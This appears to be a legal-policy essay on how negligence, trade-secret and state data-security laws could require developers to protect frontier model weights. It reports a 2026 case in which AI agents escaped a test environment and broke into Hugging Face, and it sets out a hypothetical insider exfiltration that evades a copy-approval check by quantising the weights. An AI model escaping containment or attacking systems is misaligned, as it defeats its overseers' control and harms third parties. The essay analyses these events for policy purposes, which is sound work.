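Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010 when thieves used malicious software to capture an employee's login and sent the money to Cyprus. The company's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered dual control, which requires one person to enter a payment and another to approve it. Choice Escrow declined in writing, partly because it often had only one person in the office. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled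 for the bank. It found the procedure with dual control commercially reasonable, and the Uniform Commercial Code puts the loss on a customer who refuses such a procedure and agrees in writing to use a weaker one.

The courts reached opposite results, but their reasoning is compatible. Patco's bank raised the risk through its own settings and ignored its own warnings, while Choice Escrow's bank offered an easy precaution that would probably have stopped the theft.

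A developer could not use BancorpSouth's defence, because nobody offers the public a choice about how the developer guards its weights. But a refusal by the developer's own executives could help a plaintiff. Suppose the head of security recommends in writing that two people approve every copy of the weights, and the executives refuse because it would slow research. If an engineer then takes a bribe and copies the weights alone, the written recommendation would be some of the plaintiff's best evidence.

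### Does a developer owe the public a duty at all?

A careless defendant can still win if it owed the plaintiff no duty of care. In *Dittman v. University of Pittsburgh Medical Center* (2018), thieves stole the personal and financial data of about 62,000 current and former employees and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that the medical center had required them to provide the data and had stored it on an internet-accessible system without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication. Two lower courts ruled against the employees, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reinstated the case, holding that an employer that collects and stores data in this way must use reasonable care to protect it. The court found that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty, because lax security made such a crime foreseeable.

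An Illinois appeals court, however, found no such duty in 2010, and a 2019 Georgia Supreme Court decision appears to reject one too. Plaintiffs sometimes base the duty on a federal statute instead, as the consumers suing Equifax did with Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Eighth Circuit refused to allow this in a 2019 case against the grocery company Supervalu, partly because Congress gave only the FTC the power to enforce the Act.

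People harmed with a stolen model would have a harder case than the employees in Pittsburgh, who had to give the medical center their data. A hospital attacked with a stolen model might never have dealt with the model's developer. The hospital's best argument would be that the developer created the danger by training the model and storing it badly, just as the medical center did by collecting the data. The California Supreme Court accepts that a defendant who creates a risk can owe a duty to strangers, but it also considers the consequences for society. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), it held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who caught Covid-19 from him, although her illness was foreseeable, largely because the number of possible plaintiffs was enormous. A court could reason the same way about a stolen model, which could also harm an enormous number of people.

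A statute can remove this obstacle by creating the duty, as SB 1047 would have done for suits by the attorney general. The framework laws create a duty only for what developers choose to promise.

### The Sedona formula

The Sedona working group wanted to give judges a test they could apply to security. It started from Hand's formula and changed it to compare the defendant's actual controls with a specific alternative:

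B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden, P the probability of harm and H the size of the harm. Subscript 1 stands for the controls the company had, and 2 for the controls the plaintiff says it should have had. Security was unreasonable if the extra burden of the plaintiff's proposed controls was smaller than the reduction in expected harm.

The burden includes inconvenience and lost services as well as money, and both sides of the formula count effects on the public as well as on the two parties. The harm must be of a kind the law remedies. A court must judge the risk by what was known or knowable at the time of the alleged failure, so a theft alone does not prove that the company underestimated it.

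The Sedona Conference tested the formula on a hypothetical medical laboratory attacked by an advanced persistent threat. The attackers got in through a billing manager's computer, which the laboratory had left less secure than the others so that it could run software its largest client required. Securing the computer would have cost $1,000 plus the client's business, worth $1.8 million a year in profit. Both sides agreed that a breach would cause patients $10 million in harm.

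The two sides disagreed only about probability. The state's expert estimated that securing the computer would have cut the yearly chance of a breach from 29.2% to 1%. By that estimate, the measure was worth $2.82 million a year and the laboratory's security was unreasonable. The laboratory estimated a cut from 13.2% to 10.5%, which made the measure worth $270,000 a year and its security reasonable. In the example, the judge picks the more persuasive expert.

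The working group anticipated the complaint that a cynic could get any result by choosing the right probability, and replied that security specialists have several established methods of estimating likelihood. That is a fair answer for a medical laboratory, since thousands of organizations hold patient records and many have had breaches. Hand was less confident, writing two years after the barge case that applying the formula involved "inherent uncertainties", though he still found it useful for identifying which factor would decide a case.

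### The formula applied to weights

Suppose a developer has no physical limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A limit would cost $40 million a year, mostly in slower research. The plaintiff's expert puts the yearly chance of theft at 2% without the limit and 1% with it, and estimates that a theft would do $10 billion of harm to people outside the company. Leaving aside what the developer would save for itself, the calculation is

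$40 million < (2% × $10 billion) − (1% × $10 billion) = $100 million

The limit is worth two and a half times its cost, so the developer's security was unreasonable. The developer's expert then testifies that a capable thief would get around the limit, so it would lower the chance of theft by only a tenth of a percentage point. That reduces the benefit to $10 million, which is less than the limit costs, and the developer wins. RAND's experts disagreed in the same way about this control, so both witnesses would be credible.

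The estimate of harm is at least as uncertain. If thieves could do nearly as much with a free open-weight model, the extra harm might be $1 billion. If the stolen model helped someone start an epidemic, $100 billion would be too low. The table shows the limit's yearly value under different assumptions. The law would require the limit wherever that value is above $40 million.

| Cut in the yearly chance of theft | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
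|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 percentage point | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 3 percentage points | $30 million | $300 million | $3 billion |

If a theft would cause $10 billion in harm, the verdict changes when the cut in the chance of theft is 0.4 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.6%. No record of thefts could settle whether the actual cut is above or below that threshold. If six developers each faced a 2% annual risk for ten years, the chance of no thefts would be about 30%, and at 1.6% it would be about 38%, so a decade without a theft would fit either expert's figures.

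The plaintiff has to prove its case, so this uncertainty mostly helps the developer, though it may not in front of a jury. The Sedona Conference cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as evidence that juries react badly to a company that weighed injuries purely as numbers. If a developer wrote a memo valuing an epidemic at $100 billion and rejecting a $40 million control, the memo might hurt it at trial.

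The formula gives a much firmer answer about cheap controls. If requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights costs $500,000 a year, and a theft would do $10 billion of harm, the control pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by one in 20,000. If the harm were only $1 billion, it would need to lower the chance by one in 2,000. An expert would struggle to argue that a second approval reduces the risk by less than that, given how many thefts begin with an insider. Courts could therefore reach fairly predictable results on two-person approval, multi-factor authentication and a register of copies, while their rulings on expensive defences against foreign governments would depend on whose guess they believed.

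The Sedona Conference suggests that a court that finds the calculation unworkable may turn to industry custom or statutory requirements. It also proposes presuming that a company's security was unreasonable if the company broke a law requiring a specific control. For model weights, there is little industry custom, and no general American law requires a specific control. Even a short list of controls in a statute would give courts a firmer basis for judgment than two experts' estimates, including in negligence suits the statute doesn't mention.

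### What trade-secret law asks

Trade secret law already requires owners of model weights to take reasonable steps to protect them, but only if they want to be able to sue a thief. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner "has taken reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Closed weights easily fit this definition, but a developer that left them on a public server could lose the right to sue whoever took them.

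Courts do not require very much security. In 1970, after photographers flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant to learn about a secret process, the Fifth Circuit held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the site to stop spying from aircraft. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Judge Richard Posner treated reasonableness as a question of costs and benefits, and noted that locking up engineering drawings also burdens a company, because its own engineers and suppliers need them.

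The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how the test works in the AI industry. According to the indictment, Ding copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers into a notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work. To prove that the files were trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them. The indictment listed guards, cameras, badges, two-factor authentication and a system that logged some data transfers. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

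Google's measures were good enough for this purpose even though an insider had got past them for months. That standard makes sense for deciding whether to punish a thief, who shouldn't go free just because the victim could have had better security. But meeting it is weak evidence that the security was good enough to protect other people.

The two questions have different answers in the example of the $40 million limit on outgoing data. If the developer would lose $2 billion from a theft, cutting the chance by one percentage point saves it an expected $20 million a year. A company considering only its own losses would therefore decline the limit and could still claim to have taken reasonable measures, even though people outside the company would have gained $100 million a year from the limit. A court that used trade-secret cases to interpret a public-safety statute would therefore set the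 standard too low. Developers have reason to encourage this mistake. The Sedona Conference says that a company guarding its own intellectual property should normally have "considerable flexibility", though it makes an exception where a law or industry standard requires more.

The penalty for failing the test is also badly suited to weights. The developer loses its lawsuit against the thief, but that lawsuit is worth little if the thief works for a foreign government.

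### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The first big American case about a frontier developer's security concerns the containment of AI agents, not the theft of weights. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED.

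In August a coalition of state attorneys general sent a letter about the attack, and the Iowa Attorney General said OpenAI had run the model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Alabama opened an investigation. OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

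California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had drafted Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

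Bonta's complaint alleges several failures:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment.
- It deliberately removed or left out, during experiments, the safeguards it builds into its public models.
- It missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped.
- It did not follow its own internal policies.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing and constant monitoring were misleading.

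OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

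The statement that every lab has the same problem is an appeal to custom, and after *The T.J. Hooper* it cannot be a complete defence. It might still carry some weight, because having a problem that nobody can solve at any price is different from failing to buy a cheap radio. The complaint seems written to head off that argument. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given what OpenAI knew about its models and its test environment, and does not dwell on the difficulty of controlling AI.

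The nuisance claim would bring the court back to a balancing test. California courts generally ask whether an interference with the public's rights is substantial and unreasonable, and they judge that partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. The state does not have to show that particular people lost money, which avoids the main difficulty in a damages suit. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on the claims.

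Descriptions of the case can easily mislead anyone looking for a precedent on weights. Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "failed to keep its models secure" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), but in context this means that the company failed to stop its models from getting out and attacking others. If thieves had taken the weights, OpenAI could blame the criminals, as Wyndham tried to do, but OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so it has no such outsider to blame.

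Some of the evidence may still be relevant to a case about stolen weights, because isolated systems, limits on outgoing traffic and logs that someone reviews help contain agents and prevent theft. The complaint also describes agents that obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and an agent or intruder with that access might be able to reach weights. If the case goes to trial, both sides will probably have to present expert evidence on how a careful developer isolates and monitors its most capable models, and plaintiffs in a later weight-theft case could use much of it.

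## How do state data-protection laws combine duties and lists?

State legislatures began writing security duties for personal information about two decades ago, and they have since tried most ways of combining a general duty with a list of controls. Regulators have enforced several of these laws for years, so a legislature that wants to protect model weights can study designs already in use.

State data-protection laws do little to protect model weights because they cover information about people, usually a name together with something like a social security or bank account number. A developer that keeps its customers' card details on the same network as its weights has to secure that network, which also helps protect the weights. If the developer moves them to machines that hold no personal information, most of these duties no longer apply to the weights.

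A model that has memorized personal details from its training data may be an exception. Since 2025, personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. But the part of the Act that lets people sue after a breach defines personal information more narrowly, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the stolen weights contained something like their social security number.

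### California's bare duty

California Civil Code's *Section 1798.81.5* (2023) aims to "encourage" businesses to provide reasonable security for personal information. Its operative clause requires "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information", without listing specific controls. *Section 1798.21* of the same code is slightly more detailed, requiring state agencies to have "appropriate and reasonable administrative, technical, and physical safeguards", which is close to the wording of SB 1047.

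In 2016 California Attorney General Kamala Harris tried to specify what reasonable security requires. After reviewing 657 data breaches from the previous four years, her office published a report recommending the Critical Security Controls, a prioritized list of 20 measures maintained by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS). The list starts with an inventory of devices, because an organization can't protect data on its laptops until it knows which laptops it has. The report called the list a minimum and stated that failing to implement every control that applies to an organization "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

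The statement leaves more room for judgment than the bright-line rule described in Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, which called the report an effort to "regulate-by-report". Each control breaks down into more specific actions, and an organization chooses the ones that suit its size and data. A small company might count its computers by hand, while a large one would need software. The report is also only a recommendation, so a court could find that a company without all the controls had been reasonable.

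In 2021 the CIS reorganized its list into 18 controls, so the statement about "the 20 controls" now refers to an old edition. A 2019 California bill would have defined reasonable security by reference to NIST standards, but the definition did not become law.

The duty can have legal consequences. In June 2024 Blackbaud, a software company that serves charities, agreed to pay California $6.75 million over a 2020 data breach and to make specific security improvements. As with the FTC's recent orders, these requirements came at the end of the case.

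The CCPA has allowed private lawsuits since January 2020. California was the first state to give consumers a claim with fixed damages when a business's poor security exposes their data, according to Law360's *What Constitutes Reasonable Security Per Calif. Privacy Law* (2020). The claim covers only unencrypted data, and the theft must be "a result of the business's violation of the duty" (statutory text quoted in Constangy's *What are “Reasonable Security Procedures” under the CA Consumer Privacy Act?*). A company can owe up to $750 per person per incident, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), and the state now adjusts the figure for inflation. A breach affecting 100,000 people could cost $75 million even if nobody proved a loss. Settlements can be far smaller. The children's clothing company Hanna Andersson paid $400,000 in an early case involving about 200,000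 customers, or roughly $2 each.

California's newest requirement, in force since January 1, 2026, is a cybersecurity audit for businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk, such as those that earn more than about $26 million a year and handle the data of 250,000 people. Companies with revenue above $100 million must finish their first audit report by April 1, 2028. The auditor may be an employee if independent of the security staff. The audit must assess a list of components that includes multi-factor authentication, encryption, inventories, access controls and log management. The business then certifies to the state's privacy agency that it completed the audit.

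The audit rule requires an auditor to look for each applicable component on the list and record any gaps. It does not directly require the business to have every component. But after a breach, a company that knew about a gap and left it open would struggle to show that its security was reasonable.

### Examples in New York and a softened list in Massachusetts

New York's SHIELD Act, whose security provisions took effect in March 2020, requires "reasonable safeguards" for the private information of New York residents. Unlike California's statute, it describes a compliant program, which must have reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The Act gives examples of each, such as training employees, assessing risks in software design, testing key controls regularly and disposing of data that the business no longer needs. Companies that already comply with certain other security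 rules, including federal rules for health and finance, count as compliant.

Nearly all the Act's examples are activities, and a company can assess the risks in its software but still do little about them. The Act does not list encryption or multi-factor authentication as a requirement, so the attorney general has to argue in each case that a missing control made the safeguards unreasonable.

Massachusetts named controls ten years earlier in 201 CMR 17.00, which has applied since 2010 to anyone who owns or licenses personal information about a state resident. The regulation requires a written security program with organizational measures, such as designating an employee to run it. A second list, for computers, includes secure logins, access controls, up-to-date software patches, and encryption of personal information stored on laptops or sent over public networks.

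The computer list applies only "to the extent technically feasible". The state's guidance explains that if a reasonable technological means of achieving the required result exists, the company must use it. A company is therefore exempt while no such means exists, but the exemption ends once a reasonable product comes onto the market, without any amendment to the regulation. Several items on the list also have their own qualifiers. Patches, for example, must be "reasonably up-to-date".

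Massachusetts tested that language in 2017, when it sued Equifax over a breach caused by the company's failure to install a software patch that had been available for two months. In April 2018 a state judge refused to dismiss the claims, including those under the regulation, and Equifax settled in 2020 for about $18.2 million. A two-month delay is hard to defend for a serious flaw in a system that held data on more than 140 million people, though experts could disagree about whether a two-week delay is reasonable.

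### How New York's financial regulator changed its rule

The New York Department of Financial Services has moved its cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500, towards a list of required controls over time. According to McGeveran (2019), in *The Duty of Data Security*, the industry attacked the department's first proposal in 2016 as inflexible and overly prescriptive. The department reopened the comment period and rewrote the rule around each company's assessment of its risks. The 2017 version still named some controls, including encryption and yearly penetration tests. It required multi-factor authentication for anyone who reached the internal network from outside, unless the company's chief information security officer approved an alternative.

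The state applied both this rule and the SHIELD Act to a 2020 breach at EyeMed, which manages vision insurance. An intruder got into a mailbox that held years of customers' data. The mailbox did not require multi-factor authentication, and nine employees shared its login. The attorney general, who enforces the SHIELD Act, settled with EyeMed for $600,000 in January 2022, and the financial regulator settled for $4.5 million that October.

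The attorney general and the financial regulator both cited EyeMed's lack of multi-factor authentication. The attorney general had to treat it as a failure of reasonable security, given how sensitive the mailbox's contents were, while the financial regulator could cite a specific requirement in its own rule. The difference between the two penalties is weak evidence that a list of required controls is tougher than a reasonableness standard, because the financial regulator also accused EyeMed of wrongly certifying its compliance for several years.

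In November 2023 the department amended its rule and added more named controls:

- Multi-factor authentication now covers anyone who opens any of the company's information systems, a change that took full effect in November 2025.
- Companies must keep a complete inventory of their computer systems.
- A company may no longer substitute another control for encryption when it sends data over outside networks.
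- The largest companies need independent audits, central logging and software that detects suspicious activity on individual machines.

The security officer can approve an equally secure alternative to multi-factor authentication in writing, and must review the approval every year. The highest-ranking executive and the security officer must both sign a yearly statement certifying that the company complied or admitting that it did not.

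In the six years between the two versions, multi-factor authentication went from a control with an obvious exception for staff in the office to one that a regulator could require almost everywhere. The 2016 objection that the rule was too prescriptive seems to have been partly about its timing.

### Nevada's compulsory private standard

Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), as Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) explains. A council founded by the major card companies writes this standard, which is detailed enough for an assessor to check item by item. Other businesses must encrypt personal information that they send outside their secure systems or carry out on a storage device.

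A company that complies with the Nevada law is not liable for damages after a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. The section of the law that imposes the duty also contains this protection.

Most American businesses that take cards already have to meet PCI DSS under their contracts with banks. Making the standard law changes who can enforce it, because a statutory duty exists whatever the contracts provide. After a breach at the restaurant chain Noodles & Company, a credit union sued for negligence over violations of the standard. McGeveran notes that a federal court in Colorado rejected the claim because the parties had to rely on their contracts.

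Because the law refers to the "current version", a private council can change what Nevada requires without a legislative vote. This keeps the list up to date at no cost to the state, but it puts a lot of trust in the council. The card companies have reason to keep the standard demanding, since fraud costs them and their banks money.

### Safe harbors

Ohio's security standards are voluntary, but companies that adopt them gain a legal defense. Since November 2018, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* has let a business raise an affirmative defense, which it must prove, against a tort claim that its poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list. The list includes the CIS controls, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework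 and SP 800-53 catalogue, FedRAMP, and the international ISO 27000 standards. Companies under federal health or financial rules can qualify by conforming to those instead. When a framework changes, a company has a year to conform to the new version.

Other states copied the idea but changed both the conditions and the legal benefit. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's survey and on Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025).

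| State and year of effect | What the company needs | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A defense to tort claims |
| Utah, 2021 | The same, or a "reasonable security program" of its own | A defense to any state-law claim of unreasonable security |
| Connecticut, 2021 | A program that conforms to a recognized framework | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent |
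| Iowa, 2023 | As in Ohio, plus spending at least equal to its "maximum probable loss" | A defense to tort claims |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No gross negligence or willful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Texas, 2025 | Fewer than 250 employees and a program that conforms to a recognized framework | No exemplary damages |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | "Reasonable safeguards" and prompt notice of breaches | No civil penalties, and a defense to suits under the act |

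Some of these laws are safe harbors in name only. Tennessee's law names no framework, so a company with mediocre security gains as much from it as one with excellent security. Oklahoma protects companies that had reasonable safeguards, so a company still has to argue about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is the dispute it wants to avoid.

Under Iowa's condition, the most unusual, the whole security budget must be at least as large as the probable loss, even if the last million dollars would prevent nothing. Learned Hand's formula instead compares the cost of a particular precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a law on weights copied Iowa's condition, a developer that put the yearly chance of theft at 2% and the harm at $10 billion would have to spend $200 million a year to qualify. A developer that estimated the chance at 0.1% would need to spend only $10 million, so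 a lower estimate of the risk would make it easier to qualify.

By April 2026 Ohio's defense was more than seven years old. Crowell & Moring's survey covers nine states and Quinn Emanuel's covers six, but neither cites a court decision applying any of these laws. Such decisions may exist, but lawyers advising clients on these laws would want to mention them.

The silence is unsurprising given how breach lawsuits end. Judges dismiss many of them because the plaintiffs cannot show a legally recognized injury, and companies usually settle the rest before anyone examines their security. McGeveran cites a collection of 163 rulings in data-breach cases from 1993 to 2017. Fewer than two dozen discussed the content of the duty in any depth, and eight of those concerned a narrow federal statute on credit data. Most cases end before a court would normally reach Ohio's defense. The defense may still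 matter in settlement talks, where nobody publishes the reasoning.

Conformity is also difficult to prove. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out that frameworks such as NIST's have no standard certification process, so a company would need experts to testify that its program conforms. The plaintiff could bring other experts to testify that it does not. They could easily disagree about what "reasonably" means in "reasonably conforms" and about the factors that set the scale of the program, including the company's size and resources and the cost of security tools.

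McGeveran doubts that the Ohio defense adds much. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the company's security was unreasonable, and a company that followed a good framework would dispute that anyway. But the defense could matter when the framework is outdated. In the tugboat case, Hand held an owner liable for following industry practice when the industry had been too slow to adopt radios. An Ohio company that conforms to a listed framework, by contrast, can win even if the jury thinks the framework should have required more.

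### Do the laws really require the same things?

McGeveran compared 14 sets of security requirements. Seven came from statutes and regulators, including those of California, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, and seven came from private sources such as PCI DSS, insurers' application forms and a professional certification. He called companies' complaints that nobody could know what reasonable security meant "balderdash". He found that all 14 expect a company to take reasonable steps in light of its risks. Most also expect it to repeat a cycle of assessing its risks, writing a policy, putting someone in charge, training its staff and testing the result. They broadly agree on technical basics such as firewalls and encryption, and on serious errors to avoid.

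The state texts support the point about the cycle. Massachusetts and the New York financial regulator require nearly every step in it, and the SHIELD Act gives most of the steps as examples. Ohio requires a written program, and the frameworks it lists contain the remaining steps. California's security statute mentions none of this, so California fits the pattern only because of a nonbinding report and, since 2026, the audit rules.

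The texts agree much less on specific controls.

| Law | Multi-factor authentication | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1798.81.5 | Not named | Not named, although the CCPA's private claim covers only unencrypted data |
| New York, SHIELD Act | Not named | Not named as a safeguard |
| Massachusetts, 201 CMR 17.00 | Not required; a well-managed password will do | Laptops, portable devices, and data crossing public or wireless networks |
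| New York, 23 NYCRR 500 | Anyone who opens any company system | Data in storage and in transit, with exceptions for storage |
| Nevada | For systems that hold card data, through PCI DSS | Through PCI DSS, or for data leaving the company's secure systems |
| Ohio | Depends on the framework the company chooses | Depends on the framework |

An insurer whose staff log in with passwords alone could comply with the Massachusetts text and violate the New York financial rule. The difference is smaller in practice because the attorney general reached the same result in EyeMed's case without relying on a named control. So the convergence that McGeveran describes happens partly in enforcement, where regulators read one another's documents. The California report adopted the CIS list, Ohio listed it two years later, and the FTC borrowed from New York's financial rule when it revised its own rule for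 lenders. Because the 14 sources copy from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence of a settled view than it would be if they had reached it separately.

Two critics think a company still cannot tell whether it complies. *Response to McGeveran's The Duty of Data Security* (2019) argues that the duty McGeveran found depends so heavily on each company's own judgment of its risks that it is in effect subjective and "offers no clarity at all". Tschider, who assembled the collection of 163 rulings, writes in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty* that organizations regularly analyze their risks but still may not understand which practices a court will accept.

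A company that reads the Massachusetts regulation and the New York financial rule learns that regulators expect an inventory, a written program, someone in charge, prompt updates and encryption on laptops, so "no clarity at all" goes too far. But the critics are right that a company that completes the cycle still does not know whether the result is good enough. McGeveran partly concedes this by comparing the duty to flying an airplane, which comes with a manual but still takes a trained pilot.

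The process in these laws carries over to weights more easily than the controls do. A developer could adopt the cycle now, and the framework laws already require much of it in writing. The agreement about controls came from many breaches. California alone counted 657 in four years, which let its attorney general match common kinds of breach to the measures that would have stopped them, but nobody can do that for weights.

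### Designs that could be copied for weights

The encryption exemption would be the easiest to copy, and it would need no outside standard beyond a definition of strong encryption. Every state's breach notification law excludes data that the company had effectively encrypted, and McGeveran credits these exemptions with persuading companies to encrypt. A law on weights could likewise excuse a developer from reporting, or from a penalty, if the thief got only an encrypted copy. The exemption would have to end if the thief also got the key, as it does in several state laws, so it would not help a developer whose weights were stolen by a bribed engineer with permission to open the file.

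Massachusetts's feasibility clause would suit controls that developers are still working out, such as confidential computing. A statute could require it "to the extent technically feasible", and the duty would take effect as suitable chips reached the market. For personal data, a product's use by thousands of companies shows that it is feasible. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, though, and each could claim that its own systems were a special case, so an agency might have to announce when a control had become feasible.

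The written exceptions in New York's financial rule would work for model weights with little change. If two-person approval doesn't fit a developer's systems, the head of security could sign a document explaining the alternative and renew it each year. The requirement that executives certify compliance or admit noncompliance would also be easy to adopt, and would give them a personal reason to ask how many copies of the weights exist.

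California's audit list may be the most useful model for Illinois, where the auditor has to test a developer mainly against the developer's own promises. A state could tell auditors to examine a register of copies of the weights, the number of people with access, approval of copies, limits on outgoing data and checks on insiders, and to report what is missing. The state would not have to decide which of these controls every developer must have. RAND's lists contain enough material to write such an audit list.

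Other features of these laws would work badly for model weights. Company-size limits, like the 250-employee cut-off in Texas, would suit weights as poorly as the small-company exemptions in the FTC's rule for lenders. California's fixed damages depend on a list of people whose data the thief took, which a theft of weights doesn't produce. The nearest equivalent would be a fixed penalty payable to the state.

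Laws that name an outside standard, as Nevada's and Ohio's do, depend more than the other designs on what others have already written. A law on weights could copy Ohio's list directly, since NIST's catalogue and FedRAMP both exist. But both come in several levels of strictness, and Ohio doesn't say which level a company must meet. A developer could conform to an undemanding level and be safe from liability, with security that would stop a careless criminal but no one more capable. A law on weights would also have to name the level, and probably the kind of attacker. The standards that specify these for weights are drafts or research reports.

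The reward for compliance would also have to change, because Ohio's defense covers tort suits, which may be rare after a theft of weights. Developers would care more about protection from enforcement by the attorney general. Crowell & Moring notes that the existing safe harbors do not stop government enforcement altogether, although Oklahoma's removes civil penalties under its own act. A state that protected developers from such enforcement would give up its main means of punishing them, so it would want to be sure that the standard was good.

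Someone also has to keep the standard current. The card companies update PCI DSS because they and their banks pay for fraud. The people who know most about protecting weights work for the developers, who would bear only part of the harm from a theft and, if they wrote the standard, would be setting the terms of their own immunity. A government agency such as NIST has no such conflict, but its controls for AI developers are still only proposed.

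## Which approach protects model weights better?

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using $300 million of computing power and has not released it. The weights fill two terabytes. One engineer has permission to open them because the engineer's job is to make the model run faster. Somebody offers the engineer $3 million for a copy.

The developer encrypts its stored weights, requires a physical security key at every login and records each access. Two employees must approve any copy of the weights file. The engineer writes a short program that rounds each weight from 16 bits to four and saves the result as a new 500-gigabyte file. The approval system only checks for copies of the old file, so nobody has to approve the new one. Over 20 nights the engineer sends it out in 25-gigabyte pieces to a storage account named after one of the company's suppliers.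 The log records every transfer, but nobody reads it. Three months later a colleague tidying up old code finds the program. As far as anyone knows, the buyer has not used the model yet.

Two real events of October 2026 make this less far-fetched. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer arrested that month hid a recorder in a conference room. Officials told ABC News he was trying to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device in the back of a television about two days after it was installed, and prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the room. The charge is still an allegation. A copied file is harder to notice than a recorder, and the invented engineer went only where the job allowed.

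Later that month a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents came in through another company's software, and Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty rules (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, pay and job-offer details and Slack messages among the data the agents reached. Anthropic said that they did not reach weights or source code, that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. So the separation between office systems and weights held, but a spy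 could use those pay records and messages to help choose an engineer to bribe.

### The same theft under four laws

Under a clause like SB 1047's, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer's protections were not reasonable for a model this risky, and that the failure led to the theft. The evidence would be the access log, the developer's own protocol, other developers' practices, and expert testimony. The developer would point out that the engineer was allowed to open the weights, and that RAND's experts could not agree on whether limits on outgoing data work. The attorney general has a better argument, because the developer thought copies needed a second approval but left a gap that any engineer on the team could find. An automatic alert about 25 gigabytes going to a new address every night would also have cost very little. The state would probably win. The penalty could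 reach $30 million, a tenth of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a judge could order the developer to close the gap, but by then the buyer might have had the model for two years.

Under a framework duty, the attorney general has to show that the developer broke a commitment in its own framework. If the developer promised that two employees would approve every copy of the weights, the attorney general can prove the breach from the log, since a compressed copy is still a copy, and no expert has to testify about careful practice. If the developer promised "access controls proportionate to risk", there may be no breach. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, a third of what the engineer was offered. The attorney general might never learn of the theft, because none of the three states requires a report until somebody is hurt.

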